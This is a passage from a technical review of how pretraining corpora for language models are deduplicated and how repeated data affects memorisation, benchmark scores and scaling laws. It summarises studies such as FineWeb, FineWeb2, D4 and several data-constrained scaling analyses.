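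These runs support the idea that larger models need more variety, but they do not test the explanation based on meaning. The repeats were exact copies, and two exact copies have the same gradient in any model at a given point in training. Greater sensitivity to meaning in larger models therefore cannot explain why repetition harmed them more.

### Meaning and wording

If capable models treat a translation more like a repeat, one might expect translations to help them recite the original. Yet Shilov and colleagues found that memory of a passage depends mainly on shared wording, and that paraphrases count for only a fraction of an exact copy. Both findings can hold, because a gradient contains more than one kind of information. Kazdan and colleagues write the gradient of a document x with meaning z as

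$$g(x) = \mu + \delta_z + \xi_x,$$

where μ is common to all documents, δ<sub>z</sub> to all documents with the same meaning, and ξ<sub>x</sub> is specific to this wording.

A corpus might contain the sentence "The bridge reopened on Monday after repairs" and its French translation. Training on the French version could teach a capable model when the bridge reopened, making "Monday" easier to predict in the English version. But it would do little to make "after repairs" more likely than "once the repairs were finished". To recite the English sentence, the model has to get every such choice of wording right, which requires the part of the gradient specific to that wording.

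Kazdan and colleagues' result only requires the gradients of translations to be more alike than those of unrelated texts, so translations' gradients can still differ greatly because of wording.

Semantic deduplication should therefore reduce recitation mainly when the removed documents share phrases with those that remain, as documents built from the same template do. Removing translations and loose paraphrases should affect recitation much less, but it could make facts harder to recall, because rewordings helped the larger Hubble model recall biographies.

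### The missing measurements of memorisation

Nobody appears to have directly tested how selecting for diversity affects what models memorise. Tirumala, Marion, He, Li, Armingaud and their co-authors judged their models by perplexity or test scores, and Kazdan and colleagues measured loss. None measured how much training text the models could reproduce after selection, or whether the models retained facts from particular documents. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which covers models trained on video, lists a lower chance of memorising particular samples among the benefits of semantic deduplication, which removed about 30% of its training data. It gives this as a reason for deduplicating, not as a measured result.

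The closest evidence comes from removing near-duplicates, which greatly reduced the C4 models' recitation of much-copied text but had little effect on their recitation of documents without duplicates. D4 would probably reduce recitation of templates in a similar way. Its prototype pruning also favours rare documents, which could be a drawback. When Tirumala and colleagues chose a quarter of the source at random, a page unlike any other had a one-in-four chance of being in the training set, whereas D4 was almost certain to include it. If such a page contains somebody's phone number, diversification makes the model more likely to train on that number. In a single epoch, the model would still see the page only once, so the chance of reciting the number would remain small.

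The opposite problem arises for facts in crowded regions. One cluster that Tirumala and colleagues give as an example of duplication contains pages about Indian villages. The pages share a template, but each gives different figures, such as the number of cultivators (63) among the 186 main workers in Seenti, Rajasthan. SemDeDup treats pages like these as redundant, although the figures on each may appear nowhere else in the corpus. A model trained without the Seenti page could not learn its figures, and the loss would not show up in any of the 16 language tasks.

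## How dataset builders choose the amount to keep

Tirumala and colleagues chose D4's retention ratio by training a model at each setting and seeing which did best. Most teams that build large corpora do something similar. They train a small model on each of several versions of a corpus, test the models, and keep the version whose model scored highest. Researchers call this an ablation, which means removing or changing one part of a system to see what difference it makes.

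### Comparing corpora by training small models

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) used ablations to build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English corpus drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. For each version of the corpus, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of the text, and averaged their scores. To compare versions, they kept the model design and the number of training tokens the same, so only the text differed.

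The scores came from eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and general knowledge. Penedo and colleagues picked tests on which scores varied little between runs, rose steadily during training and exceeded chance even for a model of this size. They trained more than 70 models in total, using about 80,000 GPU hours.

An ablation of this kind measures how much a small model's scores on the chosen tests improve after training on a fixed number of tokens. Builders seldom use one to measure memorisation. The FineWeb team mentions reduced memorisation as a known benefit of deduplication, but it chose between methods mainly by benchmark scores, and those benchmarks don't penalise a model for reciting memorised personal data such as a phone number.

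Duplicates are also easy to miss in small training runs. Penedo and colleagues illustrated this by simulating samples from an invented corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. If a training run uses a random fraction f of that corpus, the chance that a sampled document has another copy in the sample is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>99</sup>.

| Tokens in the training run | Share of the corpus | Chance of another copy in the sample |
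|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 28 billion | 0.14% | 13% |
| 350 billion | 1.75% | 83% |
| 1 trillion | 5% | 99% |

The team used 28 billion tokens to compare filters but 350 billion for some deduplication tests. Even with 350 billion tokens, a document from the hypothetical corpus would appear 1.75 times on average, compared with 100 times in a run on the whole corpus. Ablations therefore probably understate the harm duplicates do in full-sized training.

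### Removing duplicates across snapshots or within them

FineWeb's builders removed near-duplicates with a version of MinHash that needed less computation than the one Lee and colleagues used. They computed 112 smallest hash values per document instead of 9,000 and split them into 14 groups of 8, so two documents with a Jaccard index of s match with probability 1 − (1 − s<sup>8</sup>)<sup>14</sup>. They counted every match as a duplicate, whereas Lee and colleagues checked matches further before deciding.

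| Jaccard index s | Chance of a match, FineWeb settings | Chance of a match, Lee and colleagues' settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |

The cheaper settings miss some close copies and remove some documents that have much less text in common.

At first the team removed duplicates across the whole collection, working from the newest snapshot to the oldest and deleting any document that matched one in a newer snapshot. This cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, and the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. But models trained on 350 billion tokens of the result scored little better than models trained without deduplication, and far worse than those trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus.

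To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a snapshot from 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text separately, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

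A likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online for years, so the crawler collects them repeatedly. When the program reaches the 2013 snapshot, it deletes the old copies of these pages because newer snapshots also contain them. The pages left in the 2013 snapshot match nothing newer, and many of them are junk. The corpus still contains the good pages, but only one copy of each.

Suppose ten good pages appear in all 50 snapshots, and each snapshot also has ten junk pages found nowhere else. Deduplicating within each snapshot leaves 500 good pages and 500 junk pages, counting repeated copies. Deduplicating across all the snapshots leaves ten good pages and 500 junk pages, so the good share falls from 50% to about 2%.

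When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on a sample of them performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb. They then also removed duplicates across snapshots, using four lighter methods, such as keeping one page per web address (which left 5.6 trillion tokens) or one copy of each line (4.4 trillion), but all four lowered the models' scores. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of duplicate documents, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

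This contradicted the team's assumption that removing duplicates more thoroughly would raise scores. After FineWeb, builders had reason to ask how many copies to keep as well as how to find them. However, the 2013 test shows only that the pages left after deduplicating one old snapshot were poor. It does not show that builders should keep dozens of copies of a good page, since a stricter quality filter might remove the poor pages directly.

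Keeping the copies could also do harm that benchmarks don't detect. A page that stayed online throughout could appear in the corpus 96 times, once per snapshot. In the Hubble experiments, 64 copies of a book passage left a clear trace in the largest model, although FineWeb is 30 times the size of that model's training corpus.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) reports a similar pattern in DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of 3.2 billion documents. Its builders split the text into 100 portions and removed duplicates within each one using a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which runs of words have already occurred. A MinHash search across the whole corpus would have removed 85% of the remaining documents. Yet these duplicates did not seem to lower benchmark scores. The builders suggest either that only large numbers of duplicates do harm, or that global removal discards many good documents.

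### Repeating documents according to cluster size

Global deduplication can still be useful if the builders keep a record of what it removed. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) extended the FineWeb pipeline to more than 1,000 languages, and for this corpus the builders did remove duplicates across all snapshots, one language at a time. They ran ablations in nine languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, training a separate 1.46-billion-parameter model for each language and each version of the data.

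Deduplication generally improved scores after 350 billion tokens of training, but the gain varied widely between languages, and some gained little or nothing. The size of the gain had no clear relation to how much text or how many other resources a language has.

Before keeping one document from each cluster of near-duplicates, the program recorded the cluster's size. The team then used these sizes to decide how often to repeat each surviving document, a step it calls rehydration. To estimate the quality of documents in clusters of each size, it calculated the share that its ordinary filters rejected. These filters reject documents with, for example, too much internal repetition or too few common words.

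In French, and in most of the languages the team checked, the filters rejected an unusually large share of the documents with no duplicates and of those with the most. They rejected a smaller share of documents with an intermediate number of duplicates. This agrees with the 2013 test, where text without newer copies was of poor quality, and with Wang and colleagues' finding that the most frequent lines were mainly menus and notices.

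The documents from the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times in the training data. Documents from any size with a rejection rate above the overall rate appear once, and the rest get a number in between. If r is the rejection rate for a cluster size, r<sub>all</sub> the overall rate and r<sub>min</sub> the lowest rate, linear interpolation gives the number of repeats as

$$w = 1 + 9\,\frac{r_{\text{all}} - r}{r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{min}}}.$$

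For example, if the filters reject 40% of all documents but only 20% at the best cluster size, documents at a cluster size with a 30% rejection rate get 1 + 9 × (0.1 / 0.2) = 5.5 repeats on average.

Rehydration generally raised scores, even in languages where deduplication had helped little. An earlier scheme used hand-picked repeat counts, from three for documents with two to five duplicates to ten for those with more than 1,000. Penedo and colleagues object that such counts suit only one size of dataset, and that the most-copied documents are generally worse and should appear less often.

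Rehydration could make a document easier for a model to recite than the original cluster would have, because it repeats the surviving document word for word, while the cluster may have contained slightly different versions. Shilov and colleagues found that an exact copy adds more to memorisation than an altered one. The FineWeb2 ablations would not reveal this effect, because they compared scores on tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

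Builders can also keep every copy but give each one less weight in training. SoftDedup, a 2024 method that Wang and colleagues summarise, gives a document less weight the more common its text appears to be. For instance, ten copies of a notice, each with a fifth of the usual weight, would together count as two. A document wrongly matched as a duplicate then loses some weight but stays in the corpus. Li and colleagues also call their points system soft deduplication, but it still deletes documents.

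### A formula for the number of copies

Wang and colleagues derived a rule for how many copies to keep from a side effect of sharding. Building and searching a suffix array for an entire web corpus takes a lot of computation, so builders usually split the corpus into shards and search each one separately. The program never compares copies in different shards, so some duplicates survive by chance.

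Suppose a passage has C copies, and each goes at random into one of N shards. The derivation assumes that the program keeps a copy only if it is alone in its shard, and deletes all the copies in any shard that has two or more. A given copy then survives if the other C − 1 copies all land in other shards, which has probability (1 − 1/N)<sup>C−1</sup>. The expected number of surviving copies is therefore

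$$g_N(C) = C\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}.$$

With 20 shards, a passage that appears twice has an average of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 copies left after deduplication. A passage that appears 100 times has an average of 100 × 0.95<sup>99</sup> = 0.6 copies left, so it may disappear from the corpus. Sharding therefore removes most copies of frequently repeated passages but few copies of rarely repeated ones. Wang and colleagues wanted this pattern because the rarely repeated passages in their samples included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

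But the number of copies kept depends on how many shards the builders divide the corpus into. If a passage has 20 copies, an average of 7.5 remain with 20 shards but only 2.7 with 10. Wang and colleagues therefore count the copies of each passage across the entire corpus and apply the formula directly. N then sets the strength of compression instead of the number of shards, and a larger N keeps more copies. They considered values from 20 to 100 and used 33⅓.

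They also adjusted the formula for length, because long repeated passages are more likely to be templates or wholesale copies, while a short phrase can recur by coincidence. For a passage of L characters, the number of copies to keep is

$$T(C,L) = \left\lceil 1 + \bigl(g_N(C)-1\bigr)\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{L}{512}\right)\right\rceil,$$

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. Passages of 512 characters or more keep one copy. Unlike the sharding formula, this rule never removes the last copy. The table compares the two.

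| Copies in the corpus | Expected survivors, N = 20 | Expected survivors, N = 33⅓ | Copies kept by the rule, 128 characters | Copies kept by the rule, 384 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6 | 3 |
| 33 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |

The number of copies kept rises until a passage has about 33 copies, then falls. In practice a few more survive, because the program deletes only stretches of at least 100 characters, to avoid leaving documents full of small gaps.

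To test the rule, the team trained 30-billion-parameter models on 295 billion tokens from different versions of FineWeb-Edu. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks and the score on one of them, Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge.

| Method | Tokens left | Average score | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 | 25.87 |
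| Near-duplicate documents removed | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 | 27.65 |
| Near-duplicates removed, then suffix arrays in shards | 937 billion | 52.79 | 28.67 |
| Near-duplicates removed, then one copy kept of each passage | 800 billion | 52.14 | 24.32 |
| Near-duplicates removed, then the new rule | 905 billion | 52.90 | 28.14 |

Applying the rule without first removing near-duplicate documents gave almost the same average, 52.92. Removing near-duplicate documents alone cut 84% of the tokens and slightly lowered the average. FineWeb's builders had also got disappointing results from global removal.

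The new rule scored 0.76 points higher on average than keeping one copy. This is the most useful comparison because both methods find the same duplicates and differ only in how many they keep. The rule's lead over ordinary suffix arrays was 0.11 points, which is small enough to be chance.

The one-copy model also had the lowest scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which both test factual knowledge. This is some evidence that removing every repeated passage can make a model worse at recalling facts, though the gap on TriviaQA was small and the one-copy model did comparatively well on MMLU, which also tests knowledge.

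Each run trained on 295 billion tokens, which is 37% of the smallest version of the corpus and less than 5% of the largest, so none needed to repeat its corpus. A passage with 20 copies in the largest version would appear about once in training. The experiment therefore compares mixtures of text and doesn't show how much text a longer run would need.

On web pages containing code, the rule kept 89% of 562 billion tokens and raised the average score on five tests from 37.98 to 41.40. On this data, the rule was compared only with doing no additional deduplication.

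### What builders disclose about their thresholds

Public reports usually name the deduplication method. *LSHBloom* (2024), for example, reports that the builders of the Pile, RefinedWeb and FineWeb2 used MinHash, while those of Dolma and DCLM used Bloom filters. It is harder to find out what the builders counted as a duplicate, and why.

Penedo and colleagues say that their MinHash settings target documents that are at least 75% similar, and that they used few hash functions to save computation. They used ablations to decide whether to compare documents across snapshots. FineWeb2 reused the same MinHash settings for every language.

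Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, compared four deduplication methods by training 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. Average scores ranged from 47.83 to 49.22. The lowest and highest scores both came from Bloom filters, which differed only in whether the program recorded the new text in documents it removed. This detail is unlikely to matter more than the choice between a Bloom filter and MinHash, so part of the range may be chance. The paper calls its thresholds for duplicate paragraphs and documents "predefined" but does not give them.

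To remove semantic duplicates, Li and colleagues used a points system based on measured error rates. They published the points and the total needed for removal. Error rates measure how often a deletion is a mistake, but not how many correct deletions benefit a model.

*Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, reports that removing exact duplicates cut 245 billion web pages to 97 billion. Removing near-duplicates then cut 52.6% of the tokens in the English and technical portions, with the share removed ranging from 36.0% for mathematical text to 53.4% for general English. When two documents matched, Reflection kept the one from the preferred source or of higher quality, whereas FineWeb's builders had kept one at random. Reflection accepted some false matches in order to work faster and find more duplicates.

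According to the report, Reflection removed a document for containing test material if the document included at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item. The report does not give the similarity threshold for near-duplicates.

Reflection also evaluated its ablations differently. It trained models of several sizes, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token), and measured their loss on held-out text. It fitted a curve to the baseline's loss at different amounts of computation, then used the curve to work out how much computation the baseline would have needed to match each altered version. A change scored 1.10 if the baseline would have needed 10% more computation to match it. Reflection treated differences of less than 5% as noise. Like benchmark scores, this measure does not show how much text a model can recite.

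Small trials normally repeat their data fewer times than the final run does, so a small, high-quality selection looks better in a trial than it would in a long run. Reflection corrected for this by shrinking the dataset in proportion to the trial. If the final run makes two passes over a trillion tokens, a trial one-hundredth as long makes two passes over 10 billion. The number of passes stays the same, but copies that deduplication missed still become rarer in the smaller sample, as in the FineWeb simulation.

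With this method, Reflection tested how much of its filtered English web text to keep. It divided the text into 20 quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens and trained models on varying numbers of the top tiers, repeating the text as needed to fill the same training budget. The best choice was the top three tiers (15% of the tokens) in the smallest trials and the top six (30%) in the largest.

In these trials, longer runs seemed to need more text. The final run was much longer than any of them, so Reflection kept the top nine tiers, or 45%. That figure was a judgement about how far the trend would continue, and it depends on how quickly text loses its value when a model trains on it again. Reflection repeated the best tiers about twice and the others less often, which was roughly 10% more efficient than treating all nine equally.

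## Experiments on repeating a smaller dataset

Reflection decided to keep 45% of its filtered web text partly by judging how quickly text loses value when a model trains on it again. Any developer who discards text has to make a similar judgement, because the training budget stays the same when the dataset shrinks:

$$\text{epochs} = \frac{\text{training tokens}}{\text{retention ratio}\times\text{source tokens}}.$$

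Training for two epochs on the half of the data that D4 selected worked better than training for one epoch on all of it, so the smaller dataset can be the better choice. That depends on how much a model still learns each time a text is repeated.

### Scaling laws

Researchers study this question with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and use to predict the loss of larger ones. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

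$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for any amount of computation we can use the law to find the N and D that minimise the loss, often quoted as about 20 tokens per parameter.

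The law assumes that every token is new. Later researchers have tried to work out what should replace D when some tokens are repeats.

### Early results

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of repeating a small part of a model's training data many times. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of those tokens were new and 10% came from a small pool of repeated text. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when the pool was 0.1% of the size of the whole run and was repeated about 100 times. Its loss on held-out text was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model trained without repetition. Repeating a larger pool a few times, or a tiny pool thousands of times, did little harm.

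Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation based on rough figures. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2, and a fully memorised text has a loss of 0. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data but becomes as bad as the smaller model at predicting the rest. Its average training loss is

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98,$$

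which is slightly better than 2.0. Training reduces the average loss, so it favours this exchange even though the model gets worse at predicting new text.

Repeating data does the most harm when the repeated subset is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses up much of the model's capacity. The model probably can't memorise 5% of the data if it appears only twice, and it needs little capacity to memorise 0.01% that appears 1,000 times.

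Repetition also damaged some abilities more than others. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, the most harmful repetition count left models predicting held-out text about as well as models 1.15 times smaller. But when a prompt repeated a *Harry Potter* paragraph several times, they predicted the next copy only as well as models up to three times smaller. Memorising the repeated data seems to have interfered with the models' general ability to continue a pattern in the prompt.

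In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) repeated the entire dataset instead of a small part of it. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, four epochs on 44 billion tokens gave a final loss only 0.5% higher than one epoch on 178 billion. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four epochs, and four epochs became a common rule of thumb.

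This result is compatible with the earlier one. By Hernandez and colleagues' reasoning, 44 billion tokens would be too much text for the model to memorise in four passes, so the repetition should do little harm to its general ability.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether deduplication is worthwhile if the developer must then repeat the remaining data. From about 178 billion tokens, they removed every text that shared a 100-character passage with another. This left 21 billion tokens, which they trained on for four epochs to fill a budget of 84 billion. The model did no better on the language tasks. Keeping the quarter of the texts with the lowest perplexity, and training on it for almost two epochs, did improve the scores. The researchers note that deduplication may have benefits their tests missed, such as less memorisation.

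### How repeated text loses value

A simple way to model repetition is to assume that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction δ of the previous pass. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, describe this as the simplest form of the earlier scaling laws. If the first pass over n texts is worth n new texts, the second is worth nδ and the third nδ². After k passes the total is

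$$n\,(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^{k-1}) = n\,\frac{1-\delta^k}{1-\delta}.$$

As k grows, δ<sup>k</sup> approaches zero and the total approaches n/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.8, a million texts are therefore worth at most 1 million / 0.2 = 5 million new ones.

| Passes over 1 million texts | Value of the last pass, in new texts | Total value, in new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 million | 1.00 million |
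| 2 | 0.80 million | 1.80 million |
| 4 | 0.51 million | 2.95 million |
| 8 | 0.21 million | 4.16 million |
| 16 | 0.04 million | 4.86 million |
| No limit | 0 | 5.00 million |

The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments suggest a slower decay, equivalent to a δ of about 0.94 and a ceiling of 16n. (Their appendix uses δ for the share of value lost at each pass instead of the share kept.)

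This form gives an estimate of how much better than average the selected text has to be. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens and enough compute to train on 100 billion. If δ is 0.8, training on a quarter of them for four epochs is worth 25 × 2.95, or about 74 billion new tokens. To match a single pass over everything, the selected text must be worth about 36% more per token than the average. If δ is 0.94, the repeated quarter is worth about 91 billion new tokens, and the selected text needs to be only 10% better.

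### When more repetition raises the loss

In experiments, the loss can start to rise again with extra passes, whereas the formula predicts that an extra pass may be useless but never harmful. Kotha and Liang trained 150-million-parameter models with 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. The models could use this text about 32 times in one training set-up and 64 times in another before overfitting, that is, becoming better at predicting the training text but worse at predicting new text of the same kind.

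Muennighoff and colleagues had already seen such rises in 2023, and their formula greatly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs. They left the effect out of the formula because they expected that suitable training settings could prevent it.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added it to the scaling law. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. For each one, they used the Chinchilla law to predict the loss as if every token were new, then compared the prediction with the actual loss. The gap widened faster and faster with each additional epoch, and was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The simplest version of their law is

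$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(Uk)^{\beta}} + P\,(k-1)\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where U is the number of distinct tokens, k is the number of epochs and P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens count fully as data in the third term, but the last term adds a penalty for overfitting.

For a given model and dataset, the loss is lowest when the gain from a little more training equals the added penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

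$$k^{*} = \left(\frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{P\,N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

Since β is less than 1, the best number of epochs rises with the amount of distinct text and falls with the size of the model.

Lovelace and colleagues then used a more detailed version of the law to choose a model size and number of epochs for a given amount of computation. They trained that model and the ones they would have chosen using two earlier laws. The table shows the results for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations.

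| Scaling law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, training smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in Muennighoff and colleagues' Chinchilla formula, which were taken from another group's training runs. Those constants explained 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explained 99% and brought the two analyses into agreement.

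The best number of epochs also depends on training settings such as weight decay, which continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes it harder for the model to fit individual texts. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength reduced the overfitting constant P by about 70%. With 250 million distinct tokens and 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the number of epochs that was optimal under the law then rose from two to six, and perplexity fell from 23.13 to 20.34. Strong weight decay made results worse when the model saw each text only once, so it is useful mainly when data are scarce.

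### Repeating a tenth of the training data

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reuses Hernandez and colleagues' design, in which a small pool supplies a tenth of the training tokens. The 2022 models were all trained on the same number of tokens regardless of size, whereas the new study scaled training length with model size, from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. Its models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and were trained on deduplicated educational web text.

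Each comparison varied only the size of the pool of repeated documents, with model size, training length and the share of repeated tokens held fixed. Halving the pool doubles how often each document in it appears in training, but repeats always take up 10% of the computation.

The loss was highest at an intermediate repetition count for every model size. The 34-million-parameter model did worst with a pool of about 50,000 tokens that it saw about 1,400 times. The 344-million-parameter model did worst with a pool of about 4.5 million tokens that it saw about 155 times. Training for longer hardly changed these repetition counts.

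At its highest, the loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repetition. But loss falls so slowly with extra computation that even a small increase is expensive. The researchers fitted the runs without repetition with

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^{5}\,C^{-0.317},$$

where C is the number of arithmetic operations. For the 344-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, this gives a loss of about 2.93 with the full budget and 3.01 with two-thirds of it. In the worst case, the model's loss was about as high as if a third of the computation had been wasted. For the smallest model, the equivalent waste was 19%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the curve rests on only six runs.

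The most damaging number of repetitions fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. If the trend continued, it would reach two for a model with about 30 billion parameters, but that is nearly a hundred times the size of the largest model in the study. The size of the most damaging pool grew in proportion to C<sup>0.93</sup>, where C is the amount of computation. Because the exponent is below 1, the pool grew slightly more slowly than computation, although the abstract describes its growth as faster.

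The researchers explain the peak with a linear regression that uses only some of the features that determine the answer. For example, a regression might predict house prices from size and age, without data on the street. In a varied sample, the effects of different streets mostly cancel out. But if one house on an expensive street appears fifty times, its price counts as fifty separate pieces of evidence that houses of that size and age cost more. When the total number of repeated entries is fixed, repeating each house more often increases the error it causes but reduces the number of houses that are repeated.

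A simplified version of their formula shows how these two effects produce a peak. Suppose there are n new examples, m visible features, and d other examples that each appear r times. If the repeated examples have nothing in common, the extra prediction error is proportional to

$$\frac{m-d}{n} + d\,\frac{n+r^2m}{(n+rm)^2}.$$

The r² appears because all copies of an example share the same hidden features, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. The table uses 900 new examples, 100 visible features and 100 repeated entries.

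| Times each repeated example appears | Distinct repeated examples | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.130 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.130 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.118 |

In the researchers' regression simulations, the size of repeated pool that hurt performance most was larger for learners with more visible features, as it was for larger language models. Such a peak in error can therefore arise without anything specific to language models, though the simulations don't prove that the peak in language models has the same cause.

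### The best repetition count for scarce text

Developers sometimes deliberately repeat scarce text, such as the little they have in a particular language or a small collection of good mathematics, so that the model sees it more often than ordinary web pages. Researchers test this by mixing the scarce text with plentiful web text and measuring the loss on held-out text of the scarce kind.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained models with 101 million to 805 million parameters on mixtures of scarce text and web text, in more than 2,000 runs. The scarce text included German, French, Swahili and mathematics. Models could benefit from 15 to 20 passes over it, well above the rule of four. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the web text, which keeps supplying new material and so delays overfitting. The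 best number of passes rose with the length of training and fell with model size.

They also tested whether a developer should repeat the best text or accept more text of slightly lower quality. The top 1% of their web text by quality was 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, models that used roughly the top 10% as their scarce text reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. In runs shorter than about 5 billion tokens, roughly the top 5% was best. In Reflection's trials, longer runs also needed a larger share of the source.

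Two later studies appear to disagree about how the best number of repetitions changes with model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, gave every model the same 100 million tokens of scarce text, which made up 80% of the training mix. On text derived from Wikipedia, the best count they tested was 48 repetitions for a 35-million-parameter model and 24 for an 80-million-parameter one. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, the best count fell from 16 at 50 million parameters to 8 at 80 million. A 520-million-parameter model also reached a loss 0.52 lower with 8 repetitions than with 16, using half as much training.

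Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, instead kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed. They tested one to seven passes over code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, and found that the best number of passes rose slightly with model size (a correlation of 0.40). When they fixed the amount of training data, the best number fell with model size.

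| Study | What happens as the model grows | What a higher count also changes | Best count in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | Scarce text stays the same | Less web text in a run of the same length | Lower |
| Wang and Kanamori | Scarce text stays the same | A longer run with more web text | Lower |
| Li and colleagues | Scarce text and run length both grow | Less web text in a run of the same length | Slightly higher |

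On the same data, a larger model has more parameters for each distinct token and overfits sooner. Lovelace and colleagues' formula illustrates the effect, although it describes training on a single corpus. With β at 0.3, it predicts that making the model ten times larger lowers the best repeat count by 83% if the amount of distinct text stays the same, but by only 41% if the text also grows tenfold.

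More data therefore explains much of the difference, but not an actual rise. Li and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which more passes help the learner acquire knowledge but also make it fit random errors in the data. As the dataset grows, each piece of knowledge appears in more examples and the errors average out, while the benefit of another pass stays about the same, so more passes become worthwhile.

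It is less clear which kind of additional text matters. In Li and colleagues' experiments, quadrupling the scarce text for a model of a given size hardly changed the best count, so the additional web text may be just as important. The best count varied more between subjects. It was about five for mathematics, which had a low loss, and lower for the other three. Loss and best count had a correlation of −0.94, but four subjects are weak evidence of a general rule.

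A developer who trains a larger model on the same data should repeat the scarce text fewer times than for a smaller model. If the developer also lengthens the training run in proportion to the model's size, the number of repetitions that worked for the smaller model will probably still work.

### Choosing a count from small trials

Reflection shrank its dataset in proportion to the size of each trial, so that the trial repeated text as often as the final run would. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by mixing 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text.

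Zhou and colleagues used small trials to estimate the best share of web text for training a 1.17-billion-parameter model. When they used a sixteenth of the final run's tokens but kept all of the Wikipedia text, the estimate was off by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the Wikipedia text to a sixteenth, the error fell to 10 percentage points.

The correction didn't always help. For a 30-million-parameter model, it increased the error from 0.25 to 0.55. For the largest model, a trend fitted to four uncorrected trials had an error of 0.014, lower than that of one corrected trial, but the four trials used 94% as many tokens as the final run. Shrinking the dataset without shrinking the model also leaves more parameters per distinct token, so by Lovelace and colleagues' law, the trial model may overfit more than the final model at the same repetition count.

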